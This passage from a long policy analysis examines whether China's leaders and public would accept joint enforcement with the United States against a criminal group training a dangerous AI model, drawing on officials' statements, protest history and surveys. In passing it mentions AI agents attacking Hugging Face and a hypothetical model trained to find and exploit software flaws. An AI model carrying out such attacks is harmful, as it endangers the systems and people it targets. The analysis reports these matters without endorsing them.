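American AI companies have told Congress for years that the country is in a race with China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that Chinese developers could use any data they liked, and that if American firms lost the right to train on copyrighted material, the race would in effect be over. OpenAI also wanted federal policy to spare it from differing state laws. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

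The argument has since moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it would oppose policies that stifled innovation or helped China gain the lead in AI. Meta set up its own committee the next month to support friendly candidates in state elections.

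Other companies use the same rivalry to argue for different policies. Anthropic has cited China as the reason for strict chip controls, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for years that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. A member of Congress can find a company to support almost any policy in the name of beating China, so the argument deserves little weight as evidence about any one policy.

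It still affects joint enforcement, because it has taught members to judge AI proposals by whether they help or hurt in the race. An operation against a criminal group passes that test easily. Large developers might even welcome one, because they lose nothing when police close an illegal data centre and could gain if governments grew stricter about the free models that compete with their paid ones. Small developers who build on free models could lose from stricter rules, and could fairly complain that two superpowers were protecting their own leading companies.

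Companies would resist enforcement that affected their own business. Detecting hidden projects might require cloud providers to identify customers and report large training runs, and those rules would probably apply to law-abiding American customers as well as foreign criminals. Lobbyists could then tell members of Congress that Washington was burdening American firms at Beijing's request.

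## Winning the agreement of the Chinese Communist Party

Outsiders can learn almost nothing from formal votes in Beijing about what the Communist Party would accept. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has the constitutional power to ratify important treaties, but it is not known to have refused one that the leadership wanted. A political commitment such as the incident channel would not need its approval. The Party's leaders would decide in private, so the best evidence of what they would accept is the posts they hold, their speeches and their past conduct.

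### Who would have to agree

Xi Jinping leads the Party, the state and the armed forces. A deal to share intelligence with the United States would almost certainly go to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven top leaders. Before that, officials would work on it in the Party's commissions, which bring the relevant ministers together under a senior leader. Xi chairs the commissions for foreign affairs, cyberspace, national security and the military. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, another Standing Committee member, heads a newer commission for science and technology.

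A proposal would probably start in the Foreign Ministry, whose coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, gave the *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026) in Xi'an in August. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also runs the office of the foreign affairs commission, so his staff would collect other departments' objections. For the Geneva talks in 2024, Beijing announced a delegation from the Foreign Ministry, the commission's office, the cyberspace regulator and the ministries for planning, science and industry. It named nobody from the Ministry of State Security or the military. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York, handles trade and finance and has no authority over that ministry or the military. The two governments would need their intelligence services to share a criminal group's location, though not to set up a hotline.

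None of these bodies has stated a position on joint enforcement, so the table is an inference from their jobs.

| Who | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Standing Committee | Protection from an AI disaster; standing as Washington's equal | Blame if the deal exposed secrets |
| Foreign Ministry | A larger part in AI policy | Goodwill among developing countries |
| Cyberspace Administration | Earlier warning of attacks and forged news | Control over what foreigners learn about Chinese networks |
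| Planning, science and industry officials | An argument for looser American chip controls | Sales of chips, cloud services and models |
| Ministry of State Security | American information on hostile groups | Secrecy of its own sources |
| Military | Warning of attacks on its systems | Secrecy of its cyber methods |

The Ministry of State Security handles both foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so it would hold much of the information that Washington wanted. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in September. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), his greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and bots to spread political rumours. He also warned that AI was getting better at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, which the group in the hypothetical case is training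 its model to do. But he complained too about countries that use an AI lead to impose technology controls in the name of national security, clearly meaning the United States. A minister with these views might accept American help against a criminal group, but he would also want to know what the Americans had learned about China while giving it.

Military officers would have a similar worry. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A joint strike on a data centre would expose Chinese hacking methods as well as American ones. But the generals are in a poor position to argue with Xi. The Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October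 2025, and the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, in January 2026.

Officials who promote industry have a different goal. The government's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and even law enforcement, according to Cowhig's introduction to his translation of Chen's article (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). An official whose career depends on that spread has reason to resist new checks on who may rent computing power.

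### Sovereignty and secrets

The Party does not face competitive elections, so it justifies its rule by prosperity, order, sovereignty and the revival of a nation that foreign powers once humiliated. In "Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order" (2021), the political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace argued that the leadership resists international demands more strongly on issues central to its survival at home. They also argued that ministries and companies have more room to shape the outcome where an issue is less central and domestic interests are divided. Joint enforcement affects several of the Party's justifications for its rule, some of them much more central to its survival than others.

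Acting against a group in a third country would not necessarily require American inspectors in China. Inspections would become an issue if Washington wanted proof that Alibaba had stopped serving the group, or if some of the servers were in China. Beijing might refuse, as it did in July 2021 when the World Health Organization proposed a second phase of research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's health commission, publicly rejected that plan as arrogant.

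China accepts foreign inspectors on some terms. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and receives routine inspections under it. In early September 2026, the head of the treaty's watchdog and diplomats from 12 countries toured sites in Jilin province where workers are recovering weapons that Japan's army left behind, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*. The visit reflected well on Beijing because the weapons were Japanese and the visitors came by invitation, but the treaty's routine inspections also cover China's own chemical industry. China seems to accept inspections because the treaty is multilateral, applies to everyone, and gives inspectors a narrow list of things to look at, whereas a bilateral AI deal would have neither the multilateral terms nor the narrow list.

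Chinese law is a smaller obstacle. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. If the FBI asked Alibaba who was renting certain machines, the company would have to wait for that approval. Xi could order it granted the same day, so the law would not stop a deal he supported. In routine cases, however, officials would be slow to sign an approval that a rival might later describe as leaking data to the Americans.

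### Self-reliance and the September reply

Washington restricts chip sales to China on national security grounds. At the opening of the Shanghai AI conference in July, Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). If Beijing joined Washington in denying chips to a third party on security grounds, it would be accepting the kind of argument it rejects when Washington restricts sales to China.

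That contradiction would be awkward but manageable, because Beijing already restricts exports. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that also covered foreign-made goods containing them, then suspended the controls in a truce with Trump. Chinese officials could cut off the group under their own licensing rules without mentioning the American list.

Chinese officials would find it harder to explain why China should help while Washington limits its chips. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for a slower global pace in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. Asked about it two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*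 (2026). The words quoted from Guo do not mention pace, so they do not show that Beijing rejects every slowdown. Global Times attacked the essay as a "Cold War playbook" because of its provisions on China. The safest conclusion is that Beijing will not discuss slowing down on terms that keep it behind. Guo's reply leaves open whether it would discuss an equal slowdown.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that Beijing would naturally ask what safety cooperation could look like while Washington restricts China's access to advanced computing. Supporters of joint enforcement, unlike supporters of a mutual pause, can answer that closing a criminal's data centre does not reduce China's computing power. Beijing could still ask for chips in return, because it knows that Washington needs Chinese suppliers to join the cut-off. Beijing's bargaining position gets stronger as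 Huawei and other Chinese makers sell more processors.

### Two powers or many

China's leaders say they oppose "hegemony", meaning domination by the strongest state, and that this applies to China too. Trump called his 2025 meeting with Xi in South Korea a "G2 meeting", according to the Indian news agency PTI, so in March 2026 a journalist asked Wang Yi about the idea. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *Wang Yi* (2026), he answered that China did not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries". In June the ministry said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

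Xi held this position throughout the autumn. At the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi, he demanded sovereign equality and non-interference in internal affairs, and said that "international rules must be written by all countries" (*Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, 2026). The day before he met Trump in Shenzhen, he again called for a multipolar world based on equality (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026).

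If the United States and China picked a target in a smaller country and shut it down, they would be doing almost exactly what Wang said China rejects. But he also said that major countries have more resources and should take on more responsibility, which Beijing could cite to justify taking part. The easiest way to reconcile the two statements is to act through the United Nations. In 2016 and 2017, American and Chinese diplomats negotiated sanctions on North Korea between themselves, and the Security Council then adopted them unanimously, so China could say it was enforcing the Council's decision. The arrangement did not last, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions.

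A Security Council resolution might take longer than the six-week training run. The host government's consent would be quicker, and Beijing has relied on such consent to pursue criminals before. After attackers killed 13 Chinese sailors on the Mekong in October 2011, China set up joint patrols with Laos, Myanmar and Thailand and searched for a drug lord, Naw Kham. Liu Yuejin, who ran the Chinese police's anti-drug bureau, later told Global Times that his team had considered bombing Naw Kham's hideout in Myanmar with a drone. They decided against it because they had orders to take him alive. Laos arrested Naw Kham in 2012 and handed him over, and China executed him the next year.

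The drone plan shows that Chinese police will at least discuss using force in a neighbour's territory when criminals have killed Chinese citizens. The United States was not involved, however. Asking Laos for a suspect makes China look strong at home, while asking jointly with Washington could make it look like a junior partner, particularly if American officials announced the operation first.

### Open models and the developing world

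Xi presents China as the country that shares AI, mostly through open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In Shanghai he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and application centres with regional groups in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab world. He also celebrated the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement has 29 signatories, and its members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan (ETV Bharat, *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi*, 2026). In New Delhi Xi told the first session of the BRICS summit that members must "keep the initiative firmly in our hands" on AI (*Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I*, 2026). The next day he offered to set up an open-source AI community for the group (Xinhua, *Highlights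 of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation*, 2026).

It is uncertain how many governments have accepted this leadership. The BRICS joint declaration did not include the open-source plan, which ETV Bharat took as a sign that India and the United Arab Emirates were unconvinced. The omission is weak evidence of their views, because the summit issued the declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi proposed the plan.

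Joint enforcement could damage this campaign. The criminal group in the hypothetical case started from a downloaded model, which could well be Chinese. If it were, investigators would ask whether its developer should have released it, and Washington would repeat Bessent's warning about Chinese models without safeguards. Beijing might therefore prefer to deal with the group alone and keep the model's name out of the news.

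The other danger is that the data centre might be in a country that China has been courting. At the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, Mao said that China "never pulls up the ladder from any country", in answer to complaints that it blocks other countries' development. Cutting off chips to a developing country's data centre would give the critics a new example, even if the tenant were a criminal. This problem would largely disappear if the host government asked for help, or if a few members of the new Shanghai organisation gave their support. China could even use the case to argue that openness and policing go together, since Xi's Shanghai speech also asked countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use".

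### Why the Party might want a deal

The Party justifies its rule partly by keeping order, which dangerous AI threatens. A model that could attack an American power grid could attack a Chinese one just as well, and the Party would find it difficult to blame the blackout on voters or a previous government. In Shanghai Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He had made a similar point to the Politburo in April 2025, saying that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Chen's article builds on that session, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported Chen's call in English eight days before the Washington summit.

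A deal would also bring the Party prestige. Chinese leaders have long wanted the United States to treat them as equals, and Xi's remarks in Washington in September about a shared responsibility for AI fit that wish. If a joint operation succeeded, Beijing could tell its public that the Americans had needed Chinese help.

Rulers sometimes compromise abroad because their hold on power is insecure. In "Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation" (2005), M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes that China had been involved in since 1949 and found that it had offered concessions in 17. He argued that trouble at home best explained these concessions. After Uyghur unrest in Xinjiang in the early 1990s, for instance, Beijing accepted less land than it had claimed from its Central Asian neighbours, whose help it wanted against separatists. Few issues are closer to sovereignty than land,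 so Fravel's finding seriously challenges the view that fear for the regime always prevents a deal.

The important difference between these cases and joint enforcement is that the United States can threaten the Party, while Kazakhstan and its neighbours could not. Congress would also probably refuse to give the help Beijing would most like from Washington, since Chen's main fear was political rumour, and much of what he calls rumour is protected speech in America.

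Xi also talks about AI's dangers more with some audiences than with others. On 19 November he asked Trump for more coordination on AI safety. The same day, he described AI to the other APEC leaders only as an engine of growth and urged them to apply it broadly (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He may have raised the risks with Trump because Trump was the one leader who could do something about them, or he may use the subject mainly to manage relations with Washington.

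### What Chinese scholars propose

Scholars in Beijing have gone further than officials in naming shared enemies. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua side, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out where they think the two governments can work together.

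Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries that small groups or even individuals could get biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and writes that neither country would benefit from this. Sun Chenghao lists terrorists and other non-state actors among the common risks and suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". These concerns are closer to the American worry about third parties than anything Xi has said in public.

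Xiao and Sun propose comparatively modest remedies. Xiao suggests more expert talks, better channels for reporting incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Sun would start with shared ways of grading risks that other countries could accept. On military matters, he would build on existing principles before attempting technical cooperation, and he insists that none of this amounts to a "G2". Neither proposes sharing intelligence on a named group, let alone shutting one down. In Xiao and colleagues' work on military AI, Qi Haotian sees a zero-sum contest in which neither side will volunteer concessions, although both have reason to avoid accidents.

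The United States and China may disagree even about what counts as dangerous. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University thinks the US government is betting on ever more capable models from a few companies, while China treats AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy under state coordination. With that approach, China may worry more about a failure in millions of ordinary applications than about one group training a powerful model.

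In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Officials could use a list like this to define the projects both countries want to stop.

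All these people write with some official tolerance, and the Tsinghua collection is in English for foreign readers. Their writing is fair evidence that Beijing permits discussion of shared non-state threats, but weaker evidence of what the security ministries would do, because scholars who regularly meet Americans are among the people in China most favourable to cooperation.

### An unchecked leader or an anxious one

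Xi's power suggests that domestic politics should hardly limit him. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. He has dismissed the two highest-ranking generals below him. In December 2022 his government dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after he had staked his reputation on it for almost three years. Outsiders saw no ministry fight over the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. On this reading, Beijing could agree to as much as Xi wants, and the objections in the table are advice he can ignore.

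The opposing view is that the main obstacle is fear for the regime, which Xi feels more than anybody. When he launched his national security doctrine in 2014, he based it on political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power. A leader who thinks this way would refuse to give Americans access to Chinese networks even if no one around him objected, so removing his rivals would not help. His subordinates may make agreement harder still. Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, argued in *Overreach* (2022) that officials under Xi compete to prove their loyalty and carry his policies to extremes. If she is right, an official ordered to share "appropriate" information with Washington would share as little as possible, especially with a Party Congress due in autumn 2027.

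Putnam's model treats the leader and the domestic players as separate, so it fits the first view better. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the result depends heavily on which view one takes.

| Highest deal that Congress accepts | If only Xi's limit of 60 counts | If the security limit of 25 binds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 90 | 60 | 25 |

As long as Congress will go no higher than 30, misjudging what Beijing would accept changes the largest possible deal by only five points. Beijing's limits become important if a serious incident makes Congress willing to do much more, because American officials might then design a joint operation that no one in Beijing could approve.

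Bargaining would be the clearest test of what limits Xi. If he faces few limits, his refusals are negotiating positions, and he should give way when Washington offers enough. If he is limited by fear for the regime, he would trade notification or parallel export controls for tariff cuts but refuse to share intelligence whatever Washington offered. Washington has not tried this, and the defence bill's ban on Blackwell chips would remove one of the few offers large enough for the test.

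The membership of the Chinese delegation is easier to observe. Beijing can send diplomats and economic officials to discuss AI indefinitely without risking any secrets. If officers from the Ministry of State Security or the police began attending and brought information about an actual group, that would considerably weaken the argument that the regime's fear sets a fixed limit on cooperation.

The first time a Chinese system causes an embarrassing accident, a prompt warning to Washington through the incident channel would also suggest that Xi can accept some loss of face for safety. Silence would be harder to interpret, as it was in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. He may have feared admitting a mistake, or Xi may have been showing displeasure.

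Both views may also oversimplify the role of fear. Deng Xiaoping accepted American-equipped listening posts in Xinjiang, a deeper intrusion than anything in the hypothetical case, because he feared the Soviet Union more than he disliked American influence. Cooperation therefore depends on whether China's leaders come to fear a third party more than they fear Washington. Chen's article ranks foreign enemies first. A large AI attack on Chinese hospitals or banks by a group with no government behind it could change that order. If it did, the Party's own press would probably blame the attack on criminals rather than "hostile forces".

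## Chinese nationalism and how far it limits the leadership

Chinese schools and newspapers have taught for decades that foreign powers humiliated the country until the Communist Party took over in 1949. A leader who agreed to police AI projects with the United States would have to justify the deal to people who grew up learning that history. Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, even though the Party has many ways to control public opinion. If the claim is true, Xi might have to refuse a deal that he and his security chiefs would otherwise accept, but if the Party can stir up and calm nationalist anger at will, the claim is mostly a bargaining tactic.

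Jessica Chen Weiss, who has long studied the question, thinks both versions are too simple. In 2013 she told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that because of nationalism, China's leaders lose standing if they look weak against foreign insults and gain it if they look firm.

### Why Beijing allows some protests and stops others

Negotiators' complaints about pressure at home are hard to believe, but elected leaders can make them more credible by committing themselves in public, because voters may punish them for backing down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Chinese leaders face no such voters, and Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, asked what else could make their complaints credible.

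One argument is that Chinese leaders can use street protests to show foreign governments that they would find it hard to compromise. Police have difficulty clearing a patriotic crowd, and the crowd may turn on the government if it compromises. A leader who lets people march therefore makes it riskier for himself to back down, and foreign diplomats can see this. If he stops the march instead, he loses some of his standing with nationalists but keeps a settlement possible. The argument depends on the crowd being a real danger to the government, since a fully staged protest would not show that backing down is risky. It also requires that the police could have stopped the protest early on.

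Weiss tested the idea in her book *Powerful Patriots* (2014), which covers protests between 1985 and 2012. She spent more than 14 months on field research and did over 170 interviews, according to the USC US-China Institute. Beijing tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996, and it has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue nationalists care about most (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2014). The Taiwan ban counts against the view that Beijing allows protests simply to let nationalists vent their anger, because on that view protests over Taiwan would be the most useful to allow.

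| Case | What Beijing did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | Allowed protests for several days | American apology and compensation; a trade deal in November |
| Spy-plane collision, April 2001 | Stopped protests | Release of the American crew after 11 days |
| Dispute with Japan, April 2005 | Allowed protests for about three weeks, then stopped them | Japan failed to win a permanent Security Council seat |
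| Dispute with Japan, September 2012 | Allowed protests for about a week, then stopped them | Japan kept the islands |

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed outdated maps. Crowds stoned the US embassy in Beijing while the ambassador was inside, and protesters set fire to the American consul's residence in Chengdu. Universities supplied buses, so the state clearly helped. But when Zhao surveyed 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities about four months later for *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today*, he found that the anger was genuine, and most of the students believed the Americans had bombed the embassy on purpose. He concluded that the anger was a momentary outrage, not the product of a long-term trend. In November, six months after the bombing, the two governments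 signed the trade agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization, so any delay the bombing caused lasted only a few months.

In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing and were detained for 11 days. This time the authorities kept students from protesting, which Weiss interprets as reassurance to Washington. The case fits her theory, but Beijing may also have had little need for protests when it already held the American crew and plane. It was also waiting for the vote on its bid for the 2008 Olympics.

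The 2005 anti-Japanese protests came as Japan campaigned for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and approved a school history textbook that critics accused of playing down wartime atrocities. Marchers damaged Japan's consulate in Shanghai on 16 April. Three days later the foreign minister told Party officials to keep people from joining unauthorised marches, and the protests ended. By then Beijing could cite them as a reason for opposing Japan's bid.

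In September 2012 Japan's government bought three privately owned islands that China also claims. Weiss and Jeremy Wallace counted 377 protests over the purchase, in 208 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities, in "The Political Geography of Nationalist Protest in China" (2015). In Xi'an a rioter fractured the skull of a Chinese man because he drove a Toyota. Protests were less common in cities with many unemployed graduates, where local officials had more reason to fear a crowd, which supports Weiss's premise that these protests are dangerous to the government. The protests may have been a believable signal of Beijing's resolve, but Tokyo did not reverse the purchase. A rival explanation for why Beijing allowed them is that the Party was weeks away from a change of leadership, and nobody competing for a post could risk looking soft on Japan.

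The four cases are good evidence that Beijing chooses when to let people march, but weaker evidence that foreign governments learn much from the choice. All four predate Xi, who took over in November 2012. China has had no anti-American street protests on a similar scale since 1999, despite tariffs and chip controls, so most of the public anger Xi has to manage is now online.

### What backing down costs

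Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston wanted to know how a Chinese leader could retreat from a crisis without paying the full price. In Quek and Johnston (2017), *Can China Back Down*, they report an experiment that they ran in China in 2015. Respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan, and the researchers varied how the leaders handled it. Four approaches seemed to soften opposition to backing down:

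- threatening economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- stressing what a war would cost the economy

American military threats might instead make the public more hostile and a retreat harder. Two of the four approaches resemble measures that joint enforcement could use, since cutting off chips and money is a kind of economic sanction and the Security Council could endorse the operation. But the comparison is loose, because the respondents were judging a leader who avoids a fight with Japan, whereas joint enforcement would mean helping a rival.

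A second pair of experiments, in Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), tested how tough talk affects Chinese citizens' views of their government's performance in territorial and maritime disputes. One experiment used an invented crisis and the other reminded people of selected recent events. They found that citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, so an authoritarian leader can face something like an audience cost. But people approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint now as the way to success later, and when it recalled China's history of injustice at foreign hands.

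Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 shows the pattern outside an experiment. Before Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, landed in Taipei, China's foreign ministry warned that the military would not sit idly by. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, suggested that the military could shoot down her plane if American fighters escorted it. When she arrived safely, many users of Weibo, China's closest equivalent to X, said they felt let down, but the government was able to withstand their disappointment. A foreign ministry spokesperson responded by calling the Chinese people rational patriots, and the military held days of live-fire exercises around the island.

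If these findings apply here, a leader is constrained mainly by his own specific promises. Wang Yi's remark that major countries should not run the world is vague enough for Xi to work around. A public vow never to join Washington in acting against a developing country would be much harder to break, but there are no reports that Beijing has made one.

Chinese nationalism also affects how foreign experts judge China's resolve. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Andrew Chubb, a political scientist at Lancaster University, asked experts in several countries to assess a hypothetical crisis with China, first as a private matter and then with Chinese public opinion added. American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down. Once public opinion was added, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries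 to raise their estimates of China's resolve. This gives Beijing a reason to publicise popular anger to Washington in particular. But the publicity also pushed experts towards military responses and standing firm more often than towards compromise.

### Is the public becoming more nationalist?

Johnston has also disputed the common belief that Chinese nationalism keeps rising. In surveys of Beijing residents that he and Peking University researchers had run since 1998, he found that younger people were less nationalistic than their elders, as ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reported. His data ended in 2015 and covered only Beijing.

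Weiss replied in "How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?" (2019), which drew on five surveys. She found that Chinese attitudes to foreign policy were more hawkish than dovish, and that young people might be less nationalist in identity but more hawkish about policy. Someone can feel no special superiority to foreigners and still want a larger navy. Policy views matter more than identity for a deal with Washington, and they can be very firm on specific disputes. In a 2024 survey, 79.7 percent supported keeping China's border claims against India even at the risk of conflict (Carter Center, 2025). The title of Zhong (2020), *Why Do Chinese Democrats Tend to Be More Nationalistic*, suggests that political reform might not soften these views either.

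Views of the United States are hostile in every recent survey, but they change with events. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, draws on telephone interviews with 1,002 adults between April and June 2025. Overall, 17 percent called the United States a friend of China. The share was 13 percent before the two governments announced a tariff truce on 12 May and 20 percent afterwards. Support for a policy of mainly friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. The margin of error was about four points for the whole sample and larger for the groups interviewed before and after the truce, so chance may explain some of the first rise but is less likely to explain the second.

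Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 people online in July and September 2025. Respondents rated the United States 2.38 out of 5 for favourability, up from 1.85 a year earlier (*Chinese Outlook on International Security*, 2025). Relations then worsened in the autumn over rare earths and tariffs. When Zeller, Sexton and Liu surveyed 2,506 adults from late October to 1 January, 73 percent saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, compared with 61 percent in their smaller summer survey (*Threat and Opportunity*, 2026).

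In Zeller and colleagues' results, 71 percent of the same respondents still saw common interests with the United States in global security and 68 percent in technological innovation, but only 29 percent did in education. Security and technology are the fields where the rivalry is fiercest, and joint enforcement would cover both. "Global security" is broad, though, and respondents were not asked about sharing intelligence or raiding a data centre.

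Respondents did want China to be treated as an equal. In *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report from the same survey that 57 percent expected a balanced trade agreement and only 5 percent expected China to make great concessions. If Washington started a new trade war, 62 percent wanted retaliation even if it harmed China's economy. Asked how to respond to American limits on chip exports, 40 percent chose restricting rare earths, 35 percent investing more in China's own chips, 21 percent getting around the limits through other countries, and only 4 percent negotiating. A deal that looked like a favour to Washington while the chip controls stayed in place would therefore be unpopular from the start.

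Nick Zeller told an audience in March that the Chinese public believe they are "living in a G2 world" and expect the Americans to meet them there, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). If he is right, ordinary Chinese people are more comfortable than their diplomats with the idea of two powers leading the world. ThePrint's *Chinese don’t want Xi to fall for Trump’s G2 gimmicks* (2025) reported that when Trump spoke of a G2 after meeting Xi in late 2025, Weibo users welcomed the recognition but doubted his motives, and some saw a trap.

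### Little public demand for protection from AI

A leader can more easily win public support for cooperation against something people fear. The Tsinghua researchers asked respondents to rate 17 threats to China from 1 to 5, and uncontrolled general or super AI ranked thirteenth. The table gives some of the ratings and the share of respondents who called each threat high or very high.

| Threat to China | Average score | High or very high |
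|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade of China | 3.28 | 44% |
| False information and manipulation online | 3.21 | 42% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Transnational organised crime | 2.93 | 33% |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 30% |
| Terrorism | 2.63 | 23% |

For now, respondents fear the United States, China's partner in any joint operation, far more than they fear the AI systems the operation would target. But 30 percent is a large minority to fear such an unfamiliar danger, and the researchers asked the question a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

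Other surveys have found great enthusiasm for AI. Stanford figures cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* show that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see it as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 percent of Americans. In a University College London survey, fewer than one in ten Chinese respondents worried that it would destroy jobs (South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*, 2026). According to *China's Last Bus*, people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they fear falling behind, so enthusiasm for AI does not rule out anxiety about it.

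Students at elite universities are closer in opinion to the scholars who want cooperation. In a 2024 survey, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, 60.7 percent said AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. But their greatest worry was surveillance, and a joint system for detecting hidden training runs could easily look like more surveillance.

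### What surveys can show under censorship

People in China have reason to be careful with interviewers, and "Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?" (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, shows that many hide their opposition to the Party. More than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent in a list experiment, in which each person says only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

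That kind of concealment probably distorts some answers more than others. Hostility to the United States is a safe opinion in China, so surveys may overstate it, and they almost certainly overstate approval of the government. Comparisons are more reliable when researchers randomly give two groups different versions of a story, because fear should affect both groups' answers about equally. No survey can measure how many people would march, or how angry they would be after a real humiliation.

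Censorship also shapes what people think before anyone surveys them. To test this, the Tsinghua researchers gave some respondents news reports on China–US trade before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. People who read nothing gave it 40.67 on average. Those who read negative reports gave it 35.27, those who read positive ones 48.05, and those who read neutral ones 49.82. These shifts of five to nine points came from one short reading and may have worn off quickly, but the Party can repeat a message every day, so it could probably prepare the public for a modest deal. This would be harder if its own newspapers had spent the previous month attacking Washington.

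### Online reactions in 2026

Much of the Chinese public's discussion of the three Trump–Xi summits in 2026 concerned status. *Salute to China* (Chen, 2026) reports that social media users were delighted when Trump saluted China's defence minister in Beijing in May. *Chinese public greets Trump in Beijing with AI memes, confidence* (The Star, 2026) quotes a Weibo user who wanted to "pour some cold water" on the excitement and wrote that China must keep its options open in case Trump tore up an agreement. In *Xi's summits with Trump and Putin* (MERICS, 2026), Claus Soong, an analyst at the German institute, compares the run of foreign visitors to the old imperial idea of all nations coming to court.

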